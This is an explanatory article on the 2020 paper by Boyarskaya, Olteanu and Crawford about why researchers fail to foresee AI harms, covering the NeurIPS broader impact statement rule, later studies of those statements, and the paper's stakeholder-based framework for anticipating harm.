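# Failures of imagination in anticipating AI harms: the 2020 paper by Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford

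## The NeurIPS rule of 2020 and the ideas behind the paper

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) is a four-page paper by Margarita Boyarskaya of New York University and Alexandra Olteanu and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research. It discusses the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do to people and the trouble researchers have foreseeing it. The paper responds to a new rule at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the work's possible effects on society. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of these statements, found much missing from them, and conjectured that researchers often overlook harms because they fail to imagine them.

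Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford presented the paper as a lightning talk at "Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research", a one-day workshop held online on 12 December 2020 as part of the conference. According to the workshop's site (2020), lightning talks were allotted five to seven minutes and submissions were limited to four pages, excluding references. Rosie Campbell, one of the organisers, reports in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2021) that 15 papers were accepted. The short format helps to explain why the paper is tentative. The three researchers call their central claim a "conjecture" and say outright that they are not offering a definitive method.

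### What the rule required

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) asked for a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and told authors to discuss both good and bad outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors had to include it in the version that went to reviewers in June and in the final version of any accepted paper.

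The organisers softened the rule in their answers to authors' questions (NeurIPS, 2020). Anyone whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have a particular application in view, could write that a broader impact discussion was "not applicable". The organisers supplied a sentence for these authors to use, which said roughly that the work had no foreseeable consequence for society. They gave other authors a template with slots for a positive impact, a negative consequence and the result of a system failure. They also said that the conference could not reject a paper solely because of this section.

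NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) told reviewers to mark whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact (yes, no or only partially). A separate question asked whether the paper itself raised ethical concerns, for instance through data that reinforce unfair bias or an application whose main purpose is to injure. The conference could reject a paper over such concerns, whatever its scientific quality, but not over a careless impact statement alone.

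In practice, ethics reviewers examined only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions that year, or roughly one in 700. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, quotes the program chairs' account. The conference had an ethics adviser and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers, who examined only papers with strong technical reviews that somebody had also flagged. The chairs rejected four papers on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally, in some cases requiring a thorough revision of the broader impact section. The blogger was uneasy even about this limited review, since the criteria behind the four rejections were not public and there is "a fine line" between policing misconduct and rejecting papers because one dislikes their research questions.

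### Where the rule came from

The idea dated from 2018, when Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues proposed in *It's Time to Do Something* (reissued 2021) that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". The twelve authors belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. They complained that computer scientists routinely advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, and compared this to a medical profession that writes about what a treatment cures and ignores its side effects. Since papers were already full of anticipated benefits, the proposal in practice meant making authors write about harms.

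They had also thought about enforcement. Reviewers should expect a paper to support its claims about impacts with arguments and citations, not just mention them. A paper likely to do more harm than good should still be published, but regularly choosing such projects should count against a researcher in hiring and promotion, as plagiarism does. They were stricter about grant proposals, because taxpayers should not have to fund research that will do them more harm than good. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

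The NeurIPS rule can be traced to Hecht's white paper, because the organisers' answers to authors referred them to it for motivation and guidance. NeurIPS adopted the section on broader impact and the demand that it cover both positive and negative outcomes. Hecht and colleagues also wanted reviewers to insist on this discussion, but at NeurIPS a reviewer who answered "no" when asked whether the section was adequate had little effect.

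In 2018, Hecht and colleagues anticipated the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that researchers make such predictions all the time when they promise benefits, and that a significant share of harmful uses is foreseeable. For example, they wrote, it had been obvious for years that self-driving vehicles could disrupt the job market. As a first test of which harms an author should "reasonably" address, they suggested any relevant harm that had already had significant press coverage. That test is fair to authors, but it only covers harms that someone has already noticed. Boyarskaya and colleagues, writing in 2020, focus on harms that nobody has yet observed or that turn up in a new setting. They regard these harms as hard to foresee, even when they look predictable afterwards.

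### A phrase that is not in the rule

In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Boyarskaya and colleagues write that NeurIPS asked for impact statements on "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". This phrase does not appear in the call for papers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, trace it to the blog post in which the organisers first announced the rule. There, the organisers begin the sentence by telling researchers to consider the beneficial applications of their work, and the quoted phrase is the second half. They also ask for consequences "both positive and negative".

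The misdescription is small, and the organisers plainly did want authors to think about misuse and failure, but it makes the rule sound like a request for a list of dangers. An author who devoted half a statement to benefits was doing what the call asked, and a theorist who wrote "not applicable" was using the organisers' written exemption. The paper criticises both practices. Its criticism may be right about what researchers owe the public, but it does not show that these authors broke the rule.

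### How researchers received it

Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues reported both praise and criticism of the rule in their 2020 abstract for the workshop. Supporters saw it as a first step towards building ethical reflection into research. Critics doubted that AI researchers were the right people to reason about social effects, which may require other expertise and the involvement of the people affected.

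*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020), another paper from the same workshop, reports on an anonymous online survey circulated through research mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people answered. Most (72%) were academics, graduate students were the largest group by career stage, and 74% had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

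| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrote the statement among the co-authors, without outside help | 83.8% |
| Time spent | under two hours for a "vast majority" |
| Found it unchallenging | almost half |
| Believed nobody took the statements into account | more than 75% |
| Thought it unclear how reviewers would judge adequacy | almost 90% |
| Felt confident or very confident that their own statement was adequate | 43.2% |
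| Disagreed that "broader impact" was the right framing | 56% |
| Said examples of statements would have helped | 92% |

The open-ended answers ranged from interest to contempt. One respondent valued a rule that "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Another remarked, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Several felt unqualified for the task.

I would not put much weight on any single percentage here, because the sample is small and self-selected, and Abuhamad and Rheault did not compare it with the NeurIPS population.

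The broad picture is more believable, since the answers fit the task the organisers had set, which had few examples, no stated standard and no penalty. If most authors spent less than two hours on the statement and expected nobody to care, some of the harms they left out may reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of imagination, which complicates the argument of Boyarskaya and colleagues.

A British experiment described by Prunkl and colleagues suggests that anticipating risks takes more than effort. Nanoscience researchers had to list environmental, health and societal risks in a grant application. Very few wrote about the environment and none about future effects on society; most kept to minor matters such as laboratory safety. The applicants had funding at stake, yet in interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other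 disciplines.

### Clarke's two failures

The paper takes its title from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who sorted bad forecasts into two classes in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He calls the first failure of nerve. In a chapter republished online as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), he defines it as a failure in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the inescapable conclusion. In 1941, for example, a Canadian astronomer calculated that a rocket would need a million tons of take-off weight for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. The right figure was about one ton. The astronomer had started from hopeless assumptions, although better calculations had been in print for years.

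The next chapter, which the same site published as *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future* (2017), is about failure of imagination. In this kind of failure, the forecaster handles the known facts correctly but does not allow that the vital facts might still be undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never learn the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies, but astronomers later did so by analysing their light with a spectroscope. The physicist Ernest Rutherford made fun of people who expected to harness the energy of the atom. He had not considered that a nuclear reaction might release more energy than it takes to start. He died in 1937, and the first chain reaction ran in Chicago five years later.

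Boyarskaya and colleagues think the first failure matters less for AI. After a run of notable advances, they argue, researchers and users have come to think that virtually every problem has some AI solution, so few need courage to believe that a system will work. The second failure matters more, in their view, because AI research now moves quickly into products that affect so much of life. They also point to a movement to address harm while a system is being designed, which makes researchers and developers responsible for imagining its consequences. This is a plausible reading of the field in 2020, though they argue it in a paragraph and offer no measurements.

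Boyarskaya and colleagues also loosen Clarke's definition, using "failure of imagination" to mean an impoverished picture of the future that does not capture how complex it will be. Clarke was writing about people who declared an invention impossible, whereas they are writing about people who expect the invention to work and overlook whom it could hurt. Clarke also treats the missing fact as out of reach, saying that Comte cannot be blamed because no one could have imagined the spectroscope. If all missed AI harms were that unforeseeable, no set of questions would help researchers find them.

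In many cases, though, the facts are already available. An author who overlooks a kind of bias that other researchers have documented has failed to draw the conclusion from them, which is closer to what Clarke meant by failure of nerve. The looser definition covers both kinds of failure, as it must, since the paper's remedy is to prompt researchers to look further. The drawback is that "failure of imagination" now covers both harms that nobody could have known about and harms that a short literature search would have turned up.

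### The dilemma of control and wicked problems

The task may be hard even for a willing and imaginative researcher. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford give two reasons for this, both taken from the literature on responsible innovation, a field that studies how to steer research towards good social outcomes while it is under way.

One idea behind the paper is a principle of David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology*. He held that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, and that this rarely happens. Early on, change is easy but nobody can foresee the need for it. By the time the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult, and time consuming". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that change becomes harder because people and institutions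 arrange their behaviour around a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it grow up and resist controls. For example, Hecht and colleagues blame mobile phones for thousands of road deaths, but by the time anyone could count the deaths, a great many people depended on their phones.

A broader impact statement falls on the early side of this dilemma. There may be no product yet, so a warning could still change how the technology affects society, but the author has little information to go on. The statement comes late for the research itself, however. Prunkl and colleagues point out that a project is complete by the time its authors submit it to a conference, whereas a funding body or an ethics board can step in near the start. Taken literally, Collingridge's principle means that nobody can predict social consequences early, which would make the statements pointless. Boyarskaya and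 colleagues must mean only that prediction is difficult, because they go on to ask which tools could help.

The other reason is that some of these problems are "wicked". A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and its solutions are not true or false, only better or worse for particular people. The paper gives the example of reducing bias or unfairness in AI systems, and contrasts it with stopping people from gaming an algorithm for personal gain, where it is much clearer what counts as success. A bank that wants its lending software to be fair might aim for equal approval rates across groups or for equal error rates, and these aims can conflict. Applicants, shareholders and regulators may each prefer a different aim, and further calculation won't settle which is right. Anyone writing an impact statement on such software therefore has to specify whom an outcome is good or bad for.

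### Two kinds of harm

When the rule arrived, researchers on fairness in computing already had two main terms for harm. A system does allocational harm when it unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity, as when lending software turns down a creditworthy applicant because of her ethnic group. It does representational harm when its output portrays people unfairly. For example, an image search for "chief executive" that returns almost only men repeats a stereotype to everyone who searches, even though no one directly loses a job because of it.

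Crawford helped establish this distinction. She co-wrote a 2017 paper on it with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, and gave an invited talk at NeurIPS that year, "The Trouble with Bias". In 2020 she, Boyarskaya and Olteanu argued that the two categories had become too narrow. They wrote that researchers kept returning to a small range of examples that suited an algorithmic fix, and overlooked other probable harms and how these affect people differently. A recommendation system can make its users anxious or steer them towards a belief without withholding anything or portraying anyone unfairly, and the three wanted researchers to count those effects as harm too.

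## Why researchers miss harms: 35 impact statements and later evidence

To find out how authors had understood the NeurIPS rule, Boyarskaya and colleagues read the broader impact statements in 35 papers accepted by the 2020 conference. They used preprints, which authors post online before a conference publishes its proceedings. They sorted their findings into ten themes, six "concerning" and four "encouraging", and illustrated each with one or two quotations.

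### The ten themes

Authors showed a concerning tendency to neglect some stakeholders, typically people from minority groups. A stakeholder is anyone a system can affect, including people who never use it. Some authors counted only benefits to companies or governments, or treated "harm" as anything that hinders deployment. Others called a system "reliable" or "secure" without specifying for whom. Others thought of harm only as war or mass disaster. Boyarskaya and colleagues found the same sentence of this last kind in three papers, describing the work as "academic in nature" and free of foreseeable risks to "defense, security, and other sensitive fields". The papers share a co-author, so this may be one person's stock sentence rather than three separate judgements.

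Authors also passed ethical responsibility to other people by blaming biased data, engineering mistakes or malicious users and ignoring what their own method made possible. For example, Hu and colleagues, who worked on image classification, warned that some engineers might "deliberately use the algorithm" in a way that damages a system's performance.

Some statements presented a technical advance as if it were already a benefit to society, and a few read like a sales pitch. Choromanski and colleagues wrote that machine learning for robotics "has potential of revolutionizing technology in the unprecedented way". Other authors treated their topic as a reason not to consider harms. Theorists suggested that their work had no impact to reflect on, and fairness researchers did not mention the limits or possible side effects of their own methods.

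Authors who did mention harms sometimes weighed them against unrelated benefits. Asano and colleagues wrote that the benefits of foundational research on public datasets "far outweighs" the downstream risks. The last concerning trend is overconfidence. Wang and colleagues conceded that their method might fail in extreme circumstances and confuse engineers, but were sure that it "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

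The encouraging statements are mostly more specific. Sharma and Kaul wrote that people who label data by hand through crowdsourcing sites could lose out from their work. Pleiss and colleagues considered both the advantages of an improvement and its risks, such as relying too much on fully automated methods. They also acknowledged that using their method well takes expertise in the field of application, which counts as an encouraging admission of uncertainty. Hu and colleagues showed the remaining encouraging trend, considering a variety of stakeholders, by discussing the research community, engineers and society in turn. Their statement also supplied two of the concerning quotations, so the themes describe individual sentences rather than whole statements or their authors.

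### How much 35 statements can show

Boyarskaya and colleagues do not report how many statements fit each theme or describe a coding procedure, such as having two people classify each statement independently and comparing the results. They quote only 12 of the 35 papers, so a reader cannot tell whether a theme rests on one statement or thirty. The sample is less than 2% of the papers at that year's conference, and they note in a footnote that some authors may have revised their statements before final publication. The survey provides good evidence that these habits existed, but almost none about how common they were.

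The classification also depends on fine judgements, as two statements about theoretical work show. In *A Shooting Formulation of Deep Learning*, Vialard, Kwitt and colleagues (2020) proposed specifying a neural network by a set of starting values that determine the parameters of every layer. Their three-sentence impact statement described the work as "theoretical and conceptual in nature and so is its likely current broader impact". Boyarskaya and colleagues classed this under concerning trends, as a case of authors using their topic as an exemption. In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*, Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (2020) called their work "primarily theoretical, making its broader impact difficult to ascertain", and Boyarskaya and colleagues classed that statement as encouraging.

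The two teams drew different conclusions from the word "theoretical". Vialard and colleagues inferred that the impact must be theoretical too, which treats the question as settled. Pfau and colleagues said they could not tell what the impact would be, and added that their algorithm might affect any area that uses machine learning, particularly computer vision and robotic manipulation. Their answer leaves more room for others to investigate.

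Still, the two statements differ little. Vialard and colleagues also hedged, beginning their sentence with "At this point", which the 2020 paper leaves out of its quotation. Pfau and colleagues do not name any harm or anyone who might suffer one. A reader could not learn from either statement what might go wrong. Boyarskaya and colleagues partly concede the point when they write that acknowledging uncertainty "can itself be a pitfall".

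### The conjecture, and the case against checklists

Boyarskaya and colleagues conjecture that researchers often miss harms through a failure of imagination. The 35 statements are consistent with this but cannot establish it, because readers can't tell from an omission whether the author never thought of the harm, chose not to mention it, or rushed the section.

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford argue that people overlook harms even when they have extensive, well-researched checklists, so forgetting is not the whole problem. Such lists tend to be general, so they often miss differences between technologies, applications and the people affected. People filling in a list also tend not to see the norms that shaped it. The three researchers suggest that a list may even narrow the search, because it influences which harms people consider, how they measure them and which trade-offs they accept.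 For example, a team building a navigation app could tick off privacy, security and fairness without considering the residents of a quiet street where the app sends traffic.

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford support their criticism of checklists by citing earlier scholarship, and they did not compare researchers with and without a checklist. It is easy to accept that checklists are too general, but the claim that they narrow people's thinking is more speculative, and the later evidence on it is mixed.

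### What larger studies counted

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, studied the same year's statements with a more explicit method. They put all 1,899 papers in random order. One researcher read statements and grouped excerpts into themes, which all three discussed at regular meetings. They stopped after 300 statements, when new ones added little, and then counted selected themes.

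In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a random sample of 231 statements from the following year, when NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but no longer required a statement. Neither team set out to test the six concerning trends, but some of their counts measure something similar.

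| Concerning trend | 300 statements from 2020 | 231 statements from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected stakeholders | 64.3% mention a group or field that the work could affect | No count |
| Responsibility passed to others | 24% indicate who should act, sometimes the authors themselves | 14% point to malicious users; 18% to misuse or use outside the intended setting |
| Technical advance taken for social benefit | 30% discuss efficiency, mostly as a technical matter | 36% dwell on positive impacts, though the conference had asked for negative ones |
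| Topic used as an exemption | 9% see no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because the work is theoretical | 7.8% say theoretical work has no societal impact |
| Harms "balanced" by benefits | No count | 1% say that the good outweighs the harm |
| Overconfidence | No count | No count |

The 64.3% includes authors who only named a field such as healthcare, or who said that other researchers would benefit, so it does not show how many overlooked the people most at risk. The figures on exemption are more informative, because they suggest that researchers can consider the consequences of theoretical work. In the 2020 sample, 27 statements (9%) gave theory as a reason the work had no societal consequences, while 30 (10%) mentioned that the work was theoretical but discussed possible effects anyway. One of these 30 suggested that its results could help people design better security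 tools.

Only two of the 231 statements from 2021 included the explicit claim that benefits outweigh harms. The rules had changed by then, and authors can play down a harm in subtler ways, so the habit may have been more common in 2020. Even so, the 2020 paper gives it the same prominence as habits that were probably much more common.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) examined all 1,898 statements from the 2020 conference. They classed 185 (10%) as opting out, for instance by writing "not applicable". The rate was 2% among Applications papers and 25% among Theory papers, so three quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement despite the exemption. These figures involve some judgement, because the researchers counted every statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and found 74 of the shorter ones ambiguous.

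Most statements were short, with a median length of 138 words. The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis. Ashurst and colleagues also found that statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". They call this measure crude because an author can imply a benefit without using any such word, but the result fits the complaint that statements emphasised benefits over harms.

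The best support for the conjecture in these studies is that authors kept returning to the same few subjects. In the sample that Nanayakkara and colleagues coded, 24% of statements discussed bias or fairness and 19.3% discussed privacy, but only 6.3% mentioned effects on work and employment. Liu and colleagues found that authors repeated a short list of malicious uses, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. By 2021 the conference was supplying a checklist and examples of harms, but authors had favoured similar subjects without them in 2020, so habit within the field had already narrowed the range of harms they considered.

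The rule change also provides a rough test of the rival view, that authors respond to incentives. Liu and colleagues found impact statements in only 32.9% of the 2021 papers, whereas about 90% of the 2020 papers contained a real attempt at one. Some authors may have covered the subject in their checklist answers instead. But researchers' imagination cannot have changed that much in a year, so obligation must explain much of what people write.

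### What researchers say about their own reasons

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 applied computer science researchers at ten North American universities. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but they did so only when a grant application, ethics board or conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Eighteen recalled at least one unintended consequence of their own research.

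The 20 researchers' explanations had more to do with working conditions than with imagination. They described pressure to publish quickly, no established method for anticipating harms, and little chance to work with people from other backgrounds. Junior researchers relied on their advisers to spot problems. Some assumed that their university's ethics board would catch harms to society, although under US rules these boards are meant to protect study participants, not to review a study's wider social effects. None reported using existing brainstorming tools, such as decks of cards with prompts about a technology's effects. Several asked for guidelines, and one wanted a checklist, a tool that Boyarskaya and colleagues distrust.

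A few of the stories do sound like failures of imagination. One team released a demonstration of a prototype and expected few visitors, but members of the public submitted more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Another case is harder to classify because the researcher already had the relevant information. He had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. He had not anticipated this, yet he added that it "is kind of why they were funding us".

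Industry researchers face different pressures. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 people with experience at 12 technology companies. They found that four things influenced how these researchers handled possible harms: their relationship with product teams, a company culture that rewards innovation and speed, misconceptions about societal impact, and a lack of support.

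In some of these cases more imagination would not have helped, because a researcher had already foreseen the harm. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm had thought about how people might misuse it, especially users under 18, but said nothing, not wanting to be "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made colleagues wary of raising concerns.

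Other interviewees lacked information. One worked closely with product teams on making mobile apps more accessible, but non-disclosure agreements kept the researcher from knowing whether a product would use the work. Many concluded that responsibility lay with the product teams. Boyarskaya and colleagues criticise this passing of responsibility, though here the researchers had some reason for it. All but two of the 25 interviewees also confused harm to society with research integrity or the treatment of study participants.

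Two interviews come closer to testing the conjecture. A computational biologist could think of only one harmful use of the work, bioweapons, and did not worry about it because they expected the government to notice. A researcher in augmented and virtual reality at a financial technology company trusted the firm's lawyers and security engineers to deal with malicious users. Deng and colleagues then took both through a draft of an impact assessment form they were developing for researchers. Prompted by the form, both identified ways people could accidentally misuse their work and agreed that these were worth writing down. Their view of the possible harms changed within an hour, while their jobs and incentives stayed the same. This is suggestive, but it involves only two people, and the session also gave them time and an attentive listener.

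Interviews probably understate how much failures of imagination contribute, because people can report being busy or afraid of annoying a manager but not a harm that has never occurred to them.

### Reading instead of brainstorming

Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote both studies that Nanayakkara led or co-led, doubts that authors should rely on their imaginations at all. Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, proposes that they discuss impacts alongside related work and cite existing critical scholarship. Authors already know how to review a literature, and they know that reviewers may object if they leave out a relevant paper. They also tend to write the related work section early, when they might still change course. Hullman sees a contradiction in the usual approach, which assumes both that consequences are hard to foresee and that people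 with no practice in thinking about them will describe them well.

Her proposal would work better for harms that somebody has already documented than for the new ones that most concern Boyarskaya and colleagues. A commenter on the post objected that researchers doing novel work might find no relevant criticism to cite, and would copy the same few references from one another to satisfy the rule. Hullman has not tested the idea, but she thinks an experiment could show whether it produces better statements.

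### Which explanation fits which trend

Failure of imagination best explains the neglect of stakeholders. An author who associates harm with war and mass disaster has too narrow a picture of who could suffer. The two researchers who found accidental misuses once prompted had a similar difficulty. An expert on impact assessments told Deng and colleagues that researchers often "stay in their comfort zone" when they consider harms. A lack of imagination may also explain some of the overconfidence, since researchers can easily feel certain that a method is harmless when they can't think of any harm.

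A failure of imagination is a poor explanation for why some authors pass responsibility to others or weigh harms against benefits, because they must have some harm in mind to do either. Limited control over later uses and a reluctance to criticise their own work are more likely causes. The statements that read like sales pitches also have a simpler explanation than a lack of imagination. In the 2021 preprint of *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst and colleagues suggest that authors may have confused the NeurIPS statement with the impact sections of funding applications, which often ask applicants to emphasise benefits.

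Theorists claimed an exemption in large part because the conference had offered them one in writing. Fairness researchers had no such permission, and their good intentions may better explain why they overlooked harms. One academic interviewed by Do and colleagues may well have been able to imagine negative consequences of her work, but she saw little sense in worrying about them because her research was meant to mitigate an existing problem.

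## The paper's proposal: who is affected, by what system, in what use

To remedy failures of imagination, Boyarskaya and colleagues propose what they call a context-aware framework of harms. A researcher would start with the people a system can affect, rather than a list of known harms, then consider what the system's design lets people do and what happens when somebody uses it. The proposal is only three short paragraphs long and leaves readers to fill in much of the detail.

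### More than two kinds of harm

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford want a new framework partly because they find the usual categories, allocational and representational harm, too narrow. They describe harms as "open, context dependent, and unobservable". Roughly, this means that nobody can list them all, the same output may hurt people in one setting but not in another, and the damage often doesn't appear in the data that developers see.

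Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford add harm to people's agency or autonomy and harm to their physical or emotional well-being. They also warn that avoiding a wider range of harms may require different design goals. The older categories both involve unfairness, so developers can often look for them by comparing groups. Comparing groups would not reveal the harm done by a social media feed that made everyone equally anxious.

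Later work supports the complaint. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, including the 2020 paper. Their initial codes add up to 169 descriptions of harm, of which only 25 were allocational or representational. Another 66 went into a category they call interpersonal harm, which includes loss of agency and diminished health and well-being. These numbers reflect how varied the descriptions were, not how often the harms occur. One of their examples is a person who kept seeing advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage. The advertisements hurt the person without withholding anything or portraying anyone unfairly.

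Shelby and colleagues also include two categories that the 2020 list does not list separately. One is quality-of-service harm, when a system works worse for some groups. They cite research in which speech recognition software got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The other is harm to society as a whole, such as election interference or environmental damage. A framework that starts with particular stakeholders may not help much in finding societal harm, because people often feel it only indirectly and it may not come from any single incident.

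### Stakeholders, affordances and use

Developers tend to think of users first, such as recruiters on LinkedIn. Boyarskaya and colleagues point out that a system can also affect people it rates, such as an academic on Rate My Professors who may never have signed up to the site, and people whose content it carries, such as musicians on Spotify.

Stakeholders also differ in vulnerability (how likely a system is to affect them) and agency (how much control they have over what it does and how they interact with it). Both may influence how serious a harm is and how readily anyone notices it. The researchers caution that demographic cues can trigger stereotypes and so limit the harms people imagine. A team thinking about "older users", for instance, might consider only whether they will find the software confusing.

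System affordances are what a design lets people do and how much control it gives them over the output. The likely harms of a search engine differ from those of specialised prediction software. A system that restricts access to a critical service directly affects the people who are denied access. One that determines how prominently someone's work is shown may affect both creators and their audience. For example, a musician ranked low on Spotify loses listeners, and the listeners hear a narrower range of music.

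Shelby and colleagues quote the case of a woman who left a controlling partner. He or she then began to appear wherever the woman went. One day her car's air conditioning turned off, and after calling customer support she discovered that a second person was using the car's app to connect. Remote control is convenient for couples who share a car, but the same feature apparently helped a stalker in this case.

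Under system use and response, Boyarskaya and colleagues consider what a system may damage (well-being, opportunities or dignity, for example), and how and why it may do so. A system may cause harm immediately or through frequent repetition, by changing beliefs or by taking an action. The harm may stem from the outcome or from the process that led to it, so people can have grounds for complaint even when a system's answer is correct.

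These headings look a little like the checklists that the three researchers distrust. The researchers intend the headings as an aid to "exploration and discovery", and the headings do direct attention to a situation rather than to a fixed set of harms. But they could still narrow the search. Shelby and colleagues concede that their own taxonomy "arguably can hinder practitioners' imagination" if people stop thinking critically about what it omits.

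### The sentiment classifier

The paper's best example of why use matters is the sentiment classifier, software that labels text as positive or negative. Developers built generic classifiers to assess product reviews, and people later used them for other purposes, such as predicting suicidal intent. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example in one sentence and do not apply their framework to it. The table below applies the framework as an illustration, and its entries go beyond the paper.

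| | Product reviews | Suicidal intent |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Shoppers, sellers and the retailer | People whose messages or medical notes the software reads, their families, and the staff who act on its scores |
| Vulnerability and agency | A seller can reply to a bad review | A person in crisis is easily hurt and may not know that software is reading the text |
| System affordances | The retailer averages many scores, so single errors matter little | Staff attach a score to one person, who may be unable to see or correct it |
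| What it may damage | Sales and purchases | Life, health, privacy and autonomy |
| How | Gradually, through ratings | At once, if staff overlook someone at risk or send police to someone who is not; slowly, if people stop writing honestly |
| Why | Wrong scores | Wrong scores, or a process in which staff read private text without consent |

The software could be identical in both columns. A more accurate classifier would reduce some of the harms in the right column, but it would not make up for the lack of consent.

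Researchers have applied general-purpose sentiment tools to suicide risk. In *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records* (2021), Bittar, Velupillai and colleagues tested six sentiment lexicons (lists of words marked positive or negative) on 198,451 texts from the records of a London mental health trust. They identified the words most typical of notes from the 30 days before a suicide attempt and checked how many of them each lexicon contained.

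The six lexicons missed most of the typical words. Weighted recall, the share of typical words that a lexicon contained, with more typical words counting for more, ranged from 0.04 to 0.36. The two intended for product reviews scored 0.11 and 0.04. None of the six contained "overdoses", "paracetamol" or "ambulance", and one marked "plan" as positive.

A lexicon is simpler than a trained classifier, and Bittar and colleagues measured vocabulary without testing how many patients a tool would overlook. Still, the mismatch makes sense, because a note recording that a patient took paracetamol and came in by ambulance is alarming but expresses no sentiment.

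The example also shows a weakness in the framework. Anyone planning to reuse the classifier could fill in the right-hand column, but the original developers would first have had to think of suicide prediction, and the three headings would not have led them to it. Shelby and colleagues likewise think that people anticipate harms best with a particular use in mind, and *AHA!* (2023), a later framework for generating examples of harm, starts from a description of a planned deployment. People writing impact statements often have no such description, because nobody has yet decided what to do with the research.

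### Four dimensions of responsible innovation

Boyarskaya and colleagues connect their proposal to the four dimensions of responsible innovation from Stilgoe and colleagues (2013). Their framework mostly supports *anticipation*, which they want researchers to practise by thinking systematically about a system's affordances, its context of use and the conflicting interests of its stakeholders. Another of the dimensions, *reflexivity*, means questioning one's own assumptions, such as that a technology is neutral or that adopting it is beneficial.

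For *inclusion*, researchers have to involve the intended beneficiaries and ask for input from people their work may affect, rather than guess what these people would say. The paper covers *responsiveness* least. In this literature, the term means being able to change course as new information arrives. The paper's closest advice is to work with experts such as social scientists and social workers over time, both when designing a model and when mitigating its harms.

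Inclusion is the most demanding of the four. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, most authors wrote their statements without outside help and in under two hours. Discussing a classifier with people who have been suicidal would take far longer and would have to start well before a conference deadline. It would also make researchers less dependent on their own imagination, since people who have lived through a crisis can describe harms that a computer scientist might never think of.

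### Are general-purpose methods neutral?

Boyarskaya and colleagues draw on reflexivity to dispute the assumption, made in some impact statements, that general-purpose algorithms are neutral and that ethics is the responsibility of whoever applies them. They argue that developers may build even a generic model with particular applications and people in mind, and that it may then perform worse for others.

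The results of Bittar and colleagues give this some support. The Opinion lexicon, compiled from product reviews on the web, has almost twice as many entries as AFINN, a lexicon for short social media posts. Yet Opinion captured fewer of the words typical of notes before a suicide attempt (a recall of 0.11 against 0.15). Bittar and colleagues suggest that Opinion's vocabulary may be too specific to reviews. But AFINN did badly too, so a tool's origin explains only part of the problem.

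The argument works best for models and word lists, which carry over patterns from the data behind them. It is harder to apply to a mathematical proof or a faster way of training any neural network, which may have no original group of users to favour. Researchers could still ask who is likely to use such work, but that question concerns other people's choices rather than a bias in their own method.

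### Allowed and forbidden uses

Researchers who accept that their model may do harm in the wrong setting can try to limit its use. Boyarskaya and colleagues distinguish a prescriptive approach, in which researchers list the uses they allow, from a restrictive one, in which they list the uses they forbid.

An allow list suits researchers who admit that they cannot predict every harmful scenario. Its drawback is that the uses they consider safe may not meet everyone's needs. If the makers of a sentiment classifier had permitted its use only on product reviews, they would have ruled out suicide prediction, but also a hospital's plan to sort patients' comments about the food. The drawback of a block list is that researchers can only forbid uses they have thought of. The paper does not state this, but it follows from the main argument.

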